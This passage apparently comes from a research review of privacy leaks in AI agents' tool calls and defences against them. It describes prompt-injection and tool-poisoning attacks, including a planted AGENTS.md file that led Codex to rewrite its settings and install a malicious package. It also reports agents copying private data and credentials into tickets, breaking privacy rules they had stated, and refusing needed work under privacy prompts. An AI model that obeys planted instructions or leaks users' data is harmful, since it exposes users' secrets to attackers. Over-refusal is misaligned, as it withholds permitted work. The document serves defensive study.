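The percentages have different denominators. If a call could include ten unnecessary facts and includes one, Li and Xu's main measure counts the whole call as a leak, while Hu and colleagues' measure gives 10%. Li and Xu also reported that the models sent 35–41% of the unnecessary details, which is the closest match to the 10–29% for the 2026 models. Newer models may leak less, but the two studies' tasks differ too much for this comparison to show that.

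Evidence from agents in actual use is scarcer. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) found that 14.0% of posts by deployed agents, and 34.6% of the agents, revealed information about the owner, not counting facts already in the agent's profile. Some owners may have approved, but probably not all, because 47.4% of the revealing posts were negative or mocking about the owner. Laboratory tests may understate the problem, since *Privacy in Action* (2025) found substantially higher privacy risks after turning a static test into one with live MCP tools.

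### Tickets, summaries and other free text

Agents leak most when they have to write at length. In AgentDAM, at least one model leaked private facts in 89 of the 96 tasks that involved writing a forum post, but in only 1 of the 26 that involved adding a product to a wish list. A post gives the agent much more room to include background details than a wish list does.

Hu and colleagues found the same in office work. Agents put 51.4% of the unneeded facts into tickets and 34.8% into handoffs, the messages that pass a job to another team. More than 80% of the `message`, `description` and `work_notes` fields that agents filled in contained at least one fact the tool didn't need. In one clinic task, GPT-5.5 largely kept to the rules while it checked the patient's identity and recorded the visit. It then wrote a summary for the administrative team that included the patient's name, phone number,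 symptom, insurance type and card digits. The team needed only the visit's status, urgency and next steps.

A strict schema for the other arguments would not have prevented this, because the agent could still have put the same facts in the summary. Removing the summary field would have prevented it, but teams use such fields to coordinate their work.

### Asking the agent to be discreet

Telling the agent not to share unnecessary information can reduce over-sharing, but it doesn't eliminate it. In Li and Xu's study, an explicit instruction with examples reduced the share of calls that over-shared from 81.5% to 36.0% for GPT-4o and from 87.5% to 50.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For Llama, it fell only from 81.0% to 76.2%. Five tasks still leaked information, including searches about addiction and bankruptcy and directions from the user's home to a rehabilitation centre.

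Zharmagambetov and colleagues had more success with a prompt that listed kinds of sensitive information and demonstrated how to reason about them. GPT-4o's leak rate fell from 36.2% to 8.5% of tasks, but the share of tasks it completed also fell, from 45.5% to 41.5%. The researchers attribute most of the lost performance across models to unnecessary refusals, such as declining to comment on a post. Fu and Fu likewise found that privacy prompts reduced leaks in newer models but made them fail more tasks.

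A vague instruction to be careful may increase over-sharing. When Roh and colleagues added one sentence telling GPT-4o to be careful not to use irrelevant information, the over-sharing rate rose from 58.9% to 86.0%. They suspect that the warning drew the model's attention to the irrelevant details. The test covered only 13 invented users on one site, so it doesn't prove that such warnings generally backfire.

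A model can also state a privacy rule correctly and then break it. *What Does It Mean for Agentic AI to Preserve Privacy?* (Mireshghallah, 2025) reports that GPT-4 leaked confidential information in 22% of conversations involving several parties, and that in half of those cases it had explicitly acknowledged the privacy requirement. GPT-4 is an old model, but the result suggests that an agent's actual tool calls are better evidence of what it will share than its answers when asked.

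### Credentials in arguments

Passwords, API keys and access tokens are especially dangerous in arguments because whoever obtains one can act as its owner until someone revokes it. In the weather request shown earlier, the client put the access token in a header, so the model did not need to see it. But a credential can enter the prompt when, for example, the user pastes it into the conversation or the agent reads it in a configuration file. The model can then copy it into any later argument.

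Agents do not seem to take extra care with such secrets. Hu and colleagues compared five kinds of private information and found that agents over-disclosed security-sensitive facts most often, at 41.1%, compared with 24.3% for direct identifiers such as names. One type of task starts with a scan of a code repository for security problems. The agent then opens a ticket, replaces an exposed key, deploys a fix and informs the owner and another team. The tool that replaces the key may need its value, but the people who read the ticket need to know only that a key leaked and where. GPT-5.5 completed one task successfully but afterwards copied operational secrets or infrastructure details into documentation or messages.

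If the agent copies a key into the ticket before replacing that key, everyone who can read the ticket has a working key. Copying the old key after replacing it is safer because the key no longer works, but details such as a database's address may still help an intruder.

### What happens to arguments afterwards

Once a tool has received an argument, neither the agent nor the user can take it back. Li and Xu consider an operator whose tool works as advertised but who logs the arguments and uses them for profiling, resale or surveillance. They assume this behaviour in order to design a defence and do not measure how many operators do it. A user would have trouble noticing, since a weather tool returns the same forecast whether its operator deletes the user's location or sells it. Company proxies that decrypt network traffic can also see the arguments.

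An operator's terms and any contract with the customer govern what it may do with the data, but users are unlikely to check them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontiers Workshop Report 1* (2026) includes a demonstration of data sharing through MCP servers, based on the premise that "Nobody Reads the Fine Print".

Sensitive data in arguments can also spread inside an organisation. In the tests by Hu and colleagues, 96.9% of the steps where agents turned a record into a ticket introduced or passed on an unneeded fact. For leaks that began this way, the last unauthorised copy appeared an average of 2.8 steps after the first. Someone who wants to delete a patient's diagnosis may therefore have to search the ticket, the handoff and any notifications, even if the agent's final answer never mentioned it.

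### When a tool is built to collect data

A malicious developer can exploit the same generosity on purpose. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ContextLeak*, identify three conditions for stealing an agent's context, which can include the user's prompt, the conversation history and the list of installed tools:

1. The agent selects the malicious tool.
2. The agent passes its context to the tool as arguments.
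3. The tool sends those arguments to the attacker.

Beretta and colleagues built a code-formatting tool with an unnecessary "context" argument. GitHub Copilot filled it in, which met the second condition. If the attacker runs a remote tool server, the third condition is met as soon as the call arrives. A local server still has to send the data out, so a sandbox that blocks its network access could prevent the leak. Jia and colleagues showed that a malicious tool can induce agents to select it and hand over their context, and that existing defences were not enough to prevent this.

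A malicious local server can also steal data without the second condition, because it may be able to read the user's files itself. Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) note in *MalTool* that these files may include the agent's memory, confidential documents and the `.env` file where developers commonly keep passwords and keys. Restricting the server's file access protects those files but not the conversation, which the agent can still send as an argument. An agent that sent only what each task required would protect the conversation even if it did not recognise the tool as malicious.

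## Trimming tool arguments before they are sent

After a model drafts a tool call, the program around it can still change the arguments before sending them. It can check each value and remove or make less specific any that the tool doesn't need. This defence doesn't depend on the model leaving out sensitive data or on the tool's operator being honest. ToolMinimize, by Li and Xu, rewrites unneeded values automatically, while ArguShield, by Fu and Fu, withholds some values and asks the user about others.

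### Why allow-or-block is too coarse

A check that can only allow or block a tool call has no good option when the call contains both needed and unneeded values. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contextualized Privacy Defense for LLM Agents*, give the example of an assistant who knows a manager's meeting time and ID number. A subordinate asks for both but is entitled only to the meeting time. If the assistant's agent drafts a reply containing both, sending the reply leaks the ID number, but blocking it also withholds the meeting time.

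Wen and colleagues simulated many such exchanges, with a separate guard model screening each outgoing message. They then trained the guard on conversations in which private data had leaked. In 100 new scenarios, the trained guard protected 83.6% of the private items, but the share of legitimate information that agents passed on fell from 79.3% to 69.0%. The guard returned only an error, even when part of a message was acceptable, so the agent had no indication of what to remove. Some agents kept resending blocked messages and eventually stopped sharing anything.

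A block can work if the agent revises its draft sensibly. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes a system, FlowSeal, that blocked an agent from writing diagnosis records to a shared page. After receiving the error, the agent wrote a vague line about supporting the client instead. Wen and colleagues had more success giving the agent specific advice before it drafted its message, such as to decline a request for a credit score. This protected 94.2% of the private items, and agents still shared 80.6% of the legitimate ones. But this approach relies on the agent following the advice, whereas a program that edits the call can remove the value itself.

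Blocking looks even worse in Li and Xu's own comparison. Their version of a defence called PrivacyChecker refused any call that would send highly sensitive data to a third party, and only 3% of their scenarios could go ahead. The original PrivacyChecker, from *Privacy in Action*, instead prompts the model to list each flow of information, judge whether it is appropriate and leave out only the unsuitable details. With GPT-4o, it reduced leaks from 33.1% to 8.3% of cases, while the average helpfulness score fell only from 2.69 to 2.45 out of 3. The 3% figure is therefore evidence against blocking whole calls, but not against the original PrivacyChecker.

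### How ToolMinimize rewrites a call

ToolMinimize processes each draft call in four stages:

1. **Classify.** It searches the arguments for ten kinds of private data, including health, financial and location details. More than 40 text patterns find items such as phone numbers, and further rules recognise names and addresses. It also looks up sensitive places and professions, so it can connect a cancer hospital with illness or a bankruptcy attorney with money trouble.
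2. **Score.** It calculates a privacy cost for the call. This is a measurement for the log and doesn't decide what to remove.
3. **Analyse.** It uses the tool's schema to decide which fields the tool needs. It marks optional fields with private data for removal and applies rules for common tools to the required ones. A weather tool gets only a city, for example.
4. **Rewrite.** It deletes a value, makes it more general, replaces it with an invented one or shortens it, as when it rounds GPS coordinates.

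If rewriting fails, ToolMinimize blocks the call by default. An administrator can instead choose to send the original or ask the user.

The third stage works best when the schema lists the minimum data each tool needs, which ordinary MCP schemas don't. Li and Xu estimate that a developer could add this list in 5–15 minutes per tool. An operator who wants more data could mark every field as necessary, so ToolMinimize flags such schemas as suspicious. An operator who exaggerated the need for only one or two fields would be harder to catch.

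### The privacy-cost formula

For each private item *p* that ToolMinimize detects, it multiplies three numbers and adds up the results:

privacy cost = Σ *S*(*p*) × *E* × *N*(*p*)

- *S* is sensitivity, from 1 for a contextual hint to 4 for a health detail or a direct identifier such as a phone number.
- *E* is exposure, which depends on who runs the tool. It is 0.2 for a tool on the user's device, 0.5 for a remote tool from the same provider, 0.8 for an outside company with a data-processing contract and 1.0 for one without.
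- *N* is necessity, which is 0 if the tool needs the data and 1 if it doesn't.

When the agent looked up the weather near the user's oncologist, it put "Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center, 1275 York Ave, NY 10065" in the `location` argument. The weather company has no contract with the user's provider, and its schema requires only a city.

| Detected item | Sensitivity | Exposure | Necessity | Cost |
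|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital name | 4 | 1.0 | 1 | 4 |
| Street address | 3 | 1.0 | 1 | 3 |
| Postcode | 3 | 1.0 | 1 | 3 |
| **Total** | | | | **10** |

ToolMinimize replaces the argument with "New York, NY". The city is still location data with a sensitivity of 3, but the tool needs it, so *N* is 0 and the total falls from 10 to 0. A score of 0 therefore means the system found no unnecessary private data in the call, which may still contain private data the tool needs.

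The result depends heavily on the schema. When a schema doesn't state the minimum, the formula treats every required field as necessary. The weather tool requires `location`, so the hospital's full name and address would have scored 0 before any trimming. The rule for weather tools could still shorten the argument, but the score would stay at 0.

The weights are also a matter of judgement. Li and Xu varied them in 110 ways, and ToolMinimize always beat the other methods that let tasks proceed. This supports using the score to compare methods, but the score is less useful for judging how harmful a particular call is. When Li and Xu had three language models rate the severity of 73 calls, they found no clear positive relationship between the ratings and the scores, although most ratings were so high that a relationship would have been hard to see.

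### How much ToolMinimize removes

Li and Xu ran 90 scenarios with three models, which produced 307 tool calls. ToolMinimize reduced the average privacy cost by 90.0% for GPT-4o, 92.0% for Claude Sonnet and 81.2% for Llama 3.3 70B. It added a median delay of under two milliseconds, which is negligible next to the time a model takes to draft a call. On schemas from 25 public MCP servers, none of which stated the minimum data needed, the reduction was 79.0%.

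These percentages cover only the private data that ToolMinimize detected. It found only about 43% of direct identifiers such as phone numbers, email addresses and social security numbers (a recall of 0.43). If a set of calls contained 100 unneeded identifiers and no other private data, ToolMinimize would find about 43 and could remove them all. That would count as a 100% reduction in privacy cost, even though the other 57 would still reach the tools. Adding a statistical model that recognises names takes another 26 milliseconds and raises recall to about 0.74, which would still miss about 26 of the 100.

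The basic system also handles free text poorly. It treats the body of an email as necessary because an email needs a body, so all the private details in it score 0 and stay there. All 18 email and message calls in the main test, out of 73 calls in total, had this problem. Yet agents over-disclose most in free-text fields, as Hu and colleagues found with tickets and handoffs.

Li and Xu therefore added an optional check in which GPT-4o judges whether the task needs each detected item. The check removed details such as a recent job loss from emails and raised the reduction on the live calls to 85–96%. It takes about 800 milliseconds per call, and Zhou and colleagues found with prompts that models are poor at judging what a task needs.

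ToolMinimize can also remove too much. Li and Xu report that 100% of the rewritten live calls were valid, meaning the arguments still fitted the schema and included the required minimum, but this doesn't show that the tools gave useful answers. When the researchers ran 20 scenarios against simulated services, 16 produced equivalent results. The other four were map requests that failed to do so because ToolMinimize had removed addresses the tool needed. On 50 scenarios modelled on an outside benchmark, it cut privacy cost by 89.1%, but only 60% of the rewritten calls were valid.

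A trimmed call can be valid but still serve the user badly. A calendar entry titled "Appointment" reveals less to the calendar company than one that names a couples counsellor, but is less helpful to someone checking their week. An invented email address can satisfy a booking tool's schema, but the user may never get the confirmation. ToolMinimize makes these changes without asking unless an administrator sets it to ask first.

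### Keep, ask or hide

ArguShield adds a middle option for values that a tool might reasonably need but that the user hasn't clearly agreed to share. It splits a draft call into individual values and checks three things about each:

- **Provenance:** whether the value came from the user's current request, a stored profile, an earlier tool result or a retrieved document, or whether the model inferred it.
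- **Task relevance:** whether the task requires the value, could merely benefit from it or has no use for it.
- **Disclosure boundary:** whether this tool is a suitable recipient for this kind of value.

ArguShield then uses fixed rules to choose one of three actions for each value. It hides a value if the task doesn't support it, the model seems to have made it up or the tool shouldn't receive it. It keeps a value only if all three checks favour sending it. It asks the user about values that may help with the task but need permission, and leaves them out of the call until the user agrees.

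In a hotel booking, for instance, ArguShield could keep the dates the user typed, ask about a phone number from the user's profile and hide a home address the hotel doesn't need. An allow-or-block check would have to allow all three or block all three.

The rules always give the same answer for the same evidence, so an auditor can trace each decision. The evidence is less certain because ArguShield has to infer what the task needs and who should receive what, and it can get either wrong. Fu and Fu removed the checks one at a time to test how much each contributed. Leaks rose most without the disclosure boundary check and also rose sharply without the provenance check. Removing the task relevance check barely affected leaks but led to more questions for the user.

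### Does it leak less than a privacy instruction?

Fu and Fu wrote 120 tasks in travel, shopping and healthcare. Half were standard and half were high-risk, with stricter limits on what each tool could receive. The researchers labelled each value "keep", "ask" or "hide" in advance and tested four models: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.1, Kimi-K2.7-Code and Qwen3.7-Plus. Their main measure is unauthorised silent release, which occurs when the agent sends a value labelled "ask" or "hide" without asking.

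They compared ArguShield against no protection and against a prompt-only guard, which is an instruction telling the model to protect privacy. The table averages the results over the four models.

| Method | Silent release, standard | Silent release, high-risk | Task success, standard | Task success, high-risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Prompt-only guard | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
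| ArguShield, user approves every request | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| ArguShield, user refuses every request | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

The prompt-only guard leaked no more than ArguShield with any of the models, and usually less, but it made agents withhold values their tasks required. The effect on task success varied widely between models. On standard tasks, Qwen3.7-Plus still succeeded 87% of the time, compared with 55% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

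An instruction may also fail when something else in the prompt contradicts it. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested two DeepSeek and three Claude models with prompts in which untrusted text claimed that a tool needed private data. Even with the strictest privacy instruction, the models put private data in 8 of 30 draft calls, all from Claude models. Each model faced only six such prompts, so this is poor evidence for ranking them, but it shows that an instruction that works for one model may not work for another.

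Fu and Fu's baselines for unprotected calls are slightly inconsistent. The table gives 0.84 and 0.76, but the breakdown by domain gives averages of 0.81 and 0.77. The difference is far too small to affect the comparison with ArguShield.

### What happens when the user says yes

ArguShield's 97% success rate assumes the user approves every request, and the silent-release rate doesn't count anything sent after approval. If ArguShield asks about a value it should have hidden and the user agrees to send it, the tool receives the value but the silent-release rate stays the same.

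ArguShield prompts the user to approve roughly one value in five, so a call with ten values would typically produce two prompts. People readily approve permission prompts, so most of the values they are asked about would probably be sent. Fu and Fu simulated the approvals, so they don't know how often real users would understand the prompts or refuse.

The row for a user who refuses everything is therefore a better test. No data is released through user approval, so the leak rate covers everything ArguShield releases. Agents still complete 93% of tasks, well above the prompt-only guard's 75% and 69%. Their success despite the refusals also suggests that most of the questions concern values the task doesn't need. In another simulation, the user approved only the first value in each batch, and agents succeeded just as often as when the user approved everything.

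These tasks ran offline, however. A real hotel might reject a booking without a phone number even if the benchmark counted it as complete.

An approval should also apply only to what the user saw. Otherwise, an agent could get approval for one set of values and send another. Dong and colleagues designed a monitor that ties each approval to a digital fingerprint of the complete call, so changing any argument cancels the approval.

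### Tests on other tools and tasks

Fu and Fu also tested ArguShield on tool schemas from 26 public MCP servers, including Shopify and GitHub. Without protection, 24 of the 26 tasks (92.3%) silently leaked at least one value. With ArguShield, one task did (3.8%), and every task still succeeded. The schemas were real, but the researchers wrote the privacy scenarios and ran the servers locally, so the test doesn't show how ArguShield would handle real customers' messier requests.

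ArguShield did less well on 123 web tasks from AgentDAM, the benchmark by Zharmagambetov and colleagues. It could examine every action before the agent took it, but 20.3% of tasks still had a silent leak, down from 79.7%. Task success fell slightly, from 96.7% to 93.5%.

On Fu and Fu's own tasks, the remaining leaks were mostly less serious. Of the values it should have held back on standard tasks, ArguShield silently released about 2% of the medical, financial and similarly sensitive ones, and 55% of the low-risk ones, such as preferences and scheduling details. It is sensible to protect the more sensitive values first, though a schedule can still reveal a good deal about someone.

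### Withholding data and completing tasks

Designers of a trimming system must choose whether it should err toward hiding too much or too little. *PAAC* (2026), which describes a system for hiding private data from cloud models, treats hiding too much as recoverable and hiding too little as an unrecoverable privacy violation. A user who gets a poor map result can supply the address and try again, but nobody can take back a diagnosis once it has been sent. This is a good reason to withhold a value when the system is unsure, although it is less convincing for an urgent task or one that the user can't repeat.

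Withholding data doesn't always make an agent perform worse. When Roh and colleagues removed irrelevant personal details from shopping requests before the agent saw them, task success rose by up to 17.9%. Someone looking for glucose test strips probably gets better results if the agent doesn't also search for products for divorced people. But the researchers had already labelled the irrelevant details, and a system in real use has to guess which ones they are.

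When Wen and colleagues trained their advice-giving model to prevent leaks, without any reward for sharing legitimate information, it protected 97.4% of the private items in new scenarios, but agents shared only 48.0% of what they should have. Adding a reward for appropriate sharing raised that figure to 80.6% and reduced protection by about three percentage points. A leak rate alone is a poor measure of a defence, because an agent that sends nothing would also have a leak rate of zero.

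### The wrong recipient and the next call

Trimming an argument for a suitable recipient doesn't help if the agent has chosen the wrong recipient. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send a summary to their manager. The agent instead picks the legal team's address from the company directory. The directory is a trusted source, so a check on where the address came from would accept it.

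Like a trimmer, IntentFlow intercepts calls before they run, but it compares the recipient, file or web address with what the user requested. In a test with 200 simulated attacks, IntentFlow let 12.0% through, compared with 50.5% for a system that checked only where values came from. All 24 attacks that got past IntentFlow changed the content of a message, event or file, which it largely doesn't check. It could therefore complement a trimmer, which examines the content but doesn't necessarily establish whom the user meant to send it to.

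IntentFlow has the same trade-off between caution and usefulness. In a separate test of destinations, its strict version blocked all 30 attacks but allowed only 14 of 30 legitimate requests. A version that asked the user about unclear cases allowed 28 of those requests, assuming the user always answered correctly.

Neither ToolMinimize nor ArguShield targets leaks spread over many calls, though ToolMinimize does give an observer less to piece together. In 13 multi-call scenarios, it reduced the number of private items that could link one call to another from 17 to 5. But it doesn't limit what a tool may receive over a whole session, and Li and Xu leave such a limit to future work. In the accounts clerk's task, a trimmer could clear the currency converter's notes field, but the values the converter needs would still add up to a picture of the firm's foreign spending.

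## How agents come to use unapproved tool servers

Trimming reduces what a tool server receives, but the agent may be using a server that nobody in the organisation has reviewed. This can happen without an attack, when someone wants a tool and connects the server that provides it. A repository, an intruder or the agent itself can also add a server.

### A line in a configuration file

A coding agent typically reads its list of tool servers from a text file. OpenAI's *Sample Configuration* shows this file for Codex, `config.toml`, which can apply to the whole machine or to one project. An entry for a local server contains the command that starts it, which often also downloads the server's code from a public package library. An entry for a remote server contains a web address. An employee can add either kind of entry in a minute and may not think of it as installing software.

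The employee has little information to help them choose a server. Anyone can publish one in MCP's public registry. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) counted 21,643 servers there in August 2026 and scanned the source code of 14,353 for security weaknesses. The median server had one star on GitHub, where developers use stars to mark projects they like. Stars had almost no correlation with the number of weaknesses the scanner reported (ρ = 0.008).

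When Kraishan checked a sample of that scanner's findings by hand, only 56% were real, and errors like these could hide a modest relationship. After adjustment for code size and age, servers with more stars did have somewhat lower odds of a serious weakness. But stars, age, licence and other visible signs together explained very little of the difference between servers, so an employee who picks a popular server learns little about its security.

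### Configuration that comes with a repository

Developers often keep an agent's configuration file in the project's repository so the whole team has the same tools. One person's change can then connect a new server for everyone who opens the project, including people who never look at the file.

Check Point Research found that Codex's command-line version would start the tool servers listed in a repository's own configuration whenever someone ran Codex there, without asking the user first. Starting a local server means running a command, so a malicious repository could run an attacker's code on the user's machine. *CVE-2025-61260* (2026), the flaw's entry in the database of INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates its severity 9.8 out of 10.

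An agent can ask whether the user trusts a folder before it loads the folder's configuration, but the contents may change after the user agrees. PromptArmor describes a developer who trusts a repository, later downloads a colleague's update that adds a tool server, and then runs Codex, which starts the server without asking again. Even someone who reads the change may miss it. In PromptArmor's example, the malicious package's name differs by only two characters from the one in OpenAI's documentation.

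OpenAI added a second review for command hooks, which are commands that Codex runs automatically at certain points. Codex skips a new or altered hook until the user approves its exact definition. Datadog Security Labs looked for another way to run code as a project opened and found that tool server entries did not get the same review.

### Forgotten servers and planted servers

When a team forgets a demonstration server, like the one in Microsoft's example, colleagues may still have their agents connected to it. Nothing prompts them to remove the connection, so their agents keep using a server that nobody maintains. If the team gives up the server's address and someone else takes it over, the agents could send data to a stranger.

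Forgotten and misconfigured servers also expose whatever data they hold. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined a random sample of internet-facing servers that required no login. Most were test or demonstration servers with no apparent sensitive data, but one intended for internal use let anyone query more than 5,000 customer records, including names, phone numbers and home or business addresses.

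An intruder who can already edit an employee's files can also plant a server by adding an entry to the agent's configuration or changing the address in an existing one. This has an advantage over copying files because the agent fetches data from mailboxes and company systems as part of its normal work and sends some of it to the planted server in ordinary tool calls.

### An agent that changes its own configuration

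A coding agent can edit files, including its own configuration file. If the agent follows instructions in text written by a stranger, the stranger may be able to choose the agent's settings.

Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, published in October 2026, describes an attempted attack on a customer's machine. The Downloads folder contained a file called `AGENTS.md`, a name developers use for project instructions that coding agents read when they start. The file looked like ordinary engineering notes, but it contained instructions for the agent to rewrite its own configuration and install a malicious package. Forever Security's software stopped the agent before any of the malicious code ran.

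Nobody knew how the file got there. Forever Security suggests that a website put it there, since a web page can save a file to the Downloads folder without a click. Operating systems ask for confirmation before running a downloaded program, but a text file triggers no warning.

*AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the company's researchers then tested the attacker's file on Codex. When they opened Codex in that folder and gave it any task, it changed its own settings and then installed the package. This worked in more than 90% of attempts. Most of the attempts used a harmless substitute that opened a calculator, and the researchers ran the real package once, on an isolated virtual machine. Codex follows such a file only in a folder it trusts, and it trusts Downloads once the user has worked there. The new settings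 applied to the whole computer, so every later Codex session ran the attacker's command, whichever project the user opened.

Codex's configuration includes its list of tool servers, so an agent that edits its settings on a stranger's instructions could also register a new server. Vaughan (2026) describes a similar flaw in Kiro, a coding agent from Amazon Web Services (AWS). Kiro could write to `mcp.json`, the file that determines its tool servers, so a prompt injection could give Kiro tools the user had never allowed. AWS now requires the user's approval before Kiro edits that file. Vaughan objects that the only barrier left is a person clicking "approve", and people readily approve permission prompts.

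Forever Security's researchers also wrote a similar file for Claude Code, which was much harder to fool. The file called for a settings change that would send Claude Code's requests to an attacker's server instead of to Anthropic, and it presented that server as a company's internal gateway. Claude accepted the change about half the time. Each request carries the user's login token and the prompt, so the attacker would receive the token and the whole conversation, which is more than a tool server gets from its arguments.

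Forever Security argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that follows an instruction file is working as designed. This seems too pessimistic, since AWS found something to change in Kiro. Forever Security also sells protection against these attacks. It found that about half of its customers run an agent in the Downloads folder, but those customers may not be typical.

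### What an unapproved server gains

The operator of an unapproved server receives every argument the agent sends to it, often including details that the tool doesn't need.

The server can also influence the agent before the agent calls it, because the host puts the server's tool descriptions into the prompt. A malicious description might contain an instruction to read a credentials file before using any tool, or to hide a step from the user. Security researchers call this tool poisoning. The instruction can affect how the agent uses other servers, including approved ones, so an unapproved server can cause a leak even if the agent never calls it.

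Researchers disagree about how common tool poisoning is. Kraishan's scanner found no cases in the public registry, but it could extract tool definitions from only 4,238 of the 13,051 code repositories, and it would have missed disguised instructions. Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, tested 414 live servers and reported tool poisoning problems in 47. Padilla's category is broader, since it includes tool definitions that change during a session, and Padilla warns that the counts depend on automated signals of unknown accuracy. Overt poisoning is therefore probably rare in the registry, but neither study gives a reliable rate for servers in general.

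A local server can get more data, because it can usually read the user's files and stored credentials without going through the agent. Trimming tool-call arguments would not protect this data.

A remote server can't read the user's files directly, but it may hold credentials that the user gave it to reach an email account or a database. Some servers take a credential from the caller and use it to log in to another service. That service's logs then attribute the server's actions to the user, which makes misuse harder to trace. Kraishan estimates that about 0.5% of the scanned servers use credentials this way, after correcting for false alarms.

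### When an approved server changes

A server can change after an organisation approves it and become one that the organisation would have rejected. It is still on the allowlist, so checking its name doesn't reveal the change.

The best-known case is postmark-mcp, the unofficial Postmark server that copied users' emails to an attacker. Koi Security reported it in September 2025. The first fifteen versions worked as advertised, but version 1.0.16 added a line of code that put the attacker's address in the blind-copy field of every email.

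A careful review of any earlier version would have found no theft, because the theft began with the update. The agent's calls would have looked the same after the update, since the agent still supplied a recipient, a subject and a message. The theft happened inside the server after the call arrived. An organisation could have avoided it by staying on a version it had checked, but many configurations fetch the latest version automatically.

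The operator of a remote server can change its list of tools at any time without publishing an update. A new tool description can change how the model uses its other tools, even though nothing on the user's machine has changed and the user may never see the description. Microsoft published a disclosure about altered tool descriptions in June 2026.

Padilla tested for changes of this kind by requesting a server's list of tools, waiting 30 seconds or calling a tool, and requesting the list again. The test flagged a server if the tools' names or schemas differed and the server had not announced the change. The test can catch a server that changes its tools quickly, but not one that waits a week.

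Kraishan measured changes over a longer period by comparing the published versions of 8,900 registry servers that had more than one. Of these servers, 51.1% had a change to their description, packages or network address, and 40.6% had at least one silent change, which Kraishan defines as a change to a server's description or destination while its identifiers stay the same.

Most of these silent changes were probably innocent. Most were rewritten descriptions, and even a corrected spelling mistake would count. The registry's description also only summarizes the server and is separate from the tool descriptions that the model reads. The 370 servers (4.2%) that moved to a different host under the same name are more worrying. Kraishan believes that most of these moves were "surely routine", but an installed client is not notified of the move, and neither the client nor the registry can distinguish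 a routine move from a takeover.

The census's 40.6% figure includes many harmless edits but misses some of the most dangerous changes. The registry doesn't record tool definitions, so an altered tool description doesn't appear there. A change like the one in postmark-mcp wouldn't count either, because the attacker changed the code and could leave everything the server advertised unchanged.

Among servers that changed, the median time from publication to the first change was zero days, so an approval can be out of date almost at once. Servers with silent changes also had about three times the odds of a serious weakness in their code. Kraishan suggests that careless maintenance may explain both, and doesn't conclude that one causes the other. Frequent unexplained changes are visible without reading the code, so a reviewer could still treat them as a reason to look more closely.

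### Why one more server can complete a leak

Even a non-malicious, stable and well-written server can make a leak possible when combined with the agent's other tools. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) studies attacks in which a stranger's text makes an agent collect private data and send it away. The agent must be able to read outside text, read private data and send data out. These three capabilities closely match Willison's lethal trifecta.

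Zhao and colleagues collected 12,230 tools from 1,360 servers. A language model identified tools that might have one of the capabilities, human reviewers checked its answers, and the researchers then ran the tools to see what they did. They confirmed 1,062 risky tools (8.7%) on 370 servers (27.2%). This is probably an undercount, since about 30% of the servers required accounts or tokens that were hard to obtain.

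| Capability | Servers with it |
|---|---|
| Reads text from outside sources | 128 |
| Reads private data | 155 |
| Sends data out | 96 |
| All three | 2 |

Only two servers in this collection could support the whole attack alone, so a reviewer who assesses servers one at a time will almost always find at least one of the three required capabilities missing. But agents use several servers together. A server picked at random from the collection would have all three capabilities about 0.15% of the time, while a random set of five would cover them about 5% of the time and a set of ten about 21%. Real users don't pick at random, and someone who wants an agent to do office work will probably choose web, file and email tools, which together give an attacker all three capabilities.

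Adding a server that may look harmless can make a leak possible when combined with the tools an agent already has. Suppose an agent can browse the web and read company files but cannot send anything out. An employee then connects a tool that posts notes to a project board. The tool does what it claims, and its operator is honest, but an instruction planted on a web page can now make the agent copy a file into a note on a board that the attacker can read.

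A malicious server can supply the hostile text through its tool descriptions and receive the stolen data in the arguments of tool calls. The attack then only requires an agent with some access to private data, which most useful agents have.

To test whether these combinations leak in practice, Zhao and colleagues built ten chains of three tools, nine of which combined tools from different servers. They asked the agent in Cursor, a code editor, to fetch a page containing a planted instruction. Nine of the ten chains leaked private data at least once in ten attempts, but only 36 of the 100 attempts succeeded. The most successful chain, which fetched a web page, read a local file and sent an email, worked eight times out of ten. The chain that never worked combined a web scraper, a work planner and a tool for creating folders in a music collection. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model is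 less likely to follow an instruction that joins unrelated tools.

The results also depended heavily on the model. In a further test of one chain across several applications, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each resisted all 75 attempts, while DeepSeek R1 leaked in 45 of 60 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 53 of 75. The researchers had set the applications to run tools without asking, so a user who checked each call might have stopped some of these leaks. Newer models may be harder to fool with the same instructions, but a fixed set of instructions is easier to resist than instructions an attacker can keep rewriting. Codex's compliance with the planted file in October 2026 also suggests that the problem persists.

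### Counting servers on the internet

Several researchers have searched the internet for MCP servers and tested their access controls. Their results differ partly because they count different things, and especially because they treat OAuth differently. OAuth is a standard way for users to log in and give a program limited access to an account, but a server without it can still require a password-like token or key.

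Zhou and colleagues found 7,973 live remote MCP servers in their May 2026 study. About 40.6% exposed their tools without any authentication, 30.5% used OAuth and 29.0% used fixed tokens or API keys. A manual check of 100 servers found only one that wasn't an MCP server, so the count seems sound.

In July 2026, Padilla confirmed 640 servers over four scans and tested 414, of which 380 (91.8%) lacked OAuth. Some of those 380 use tokens or keys, although Padilla sometimes calls the whole group unauthenticated. The one scan that counted servers whose tools required no credential found 106 out of 464, or about 23%. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, 69.6% of servers lacked OAuth.

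| Study | Servers examined | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 live remote servers | 40.6% required no authentication |
| Padilla, all scans | 414 tested live servers | 91.8% lacked OAuth |
| Padilla, one scan | 464 live servers | 23% let anyone call their tools |
| Kraishan | Source code of 14,353 registry servers | 9.6% appeared to allow open network access, or about 6.8% after correcting for false alarms |

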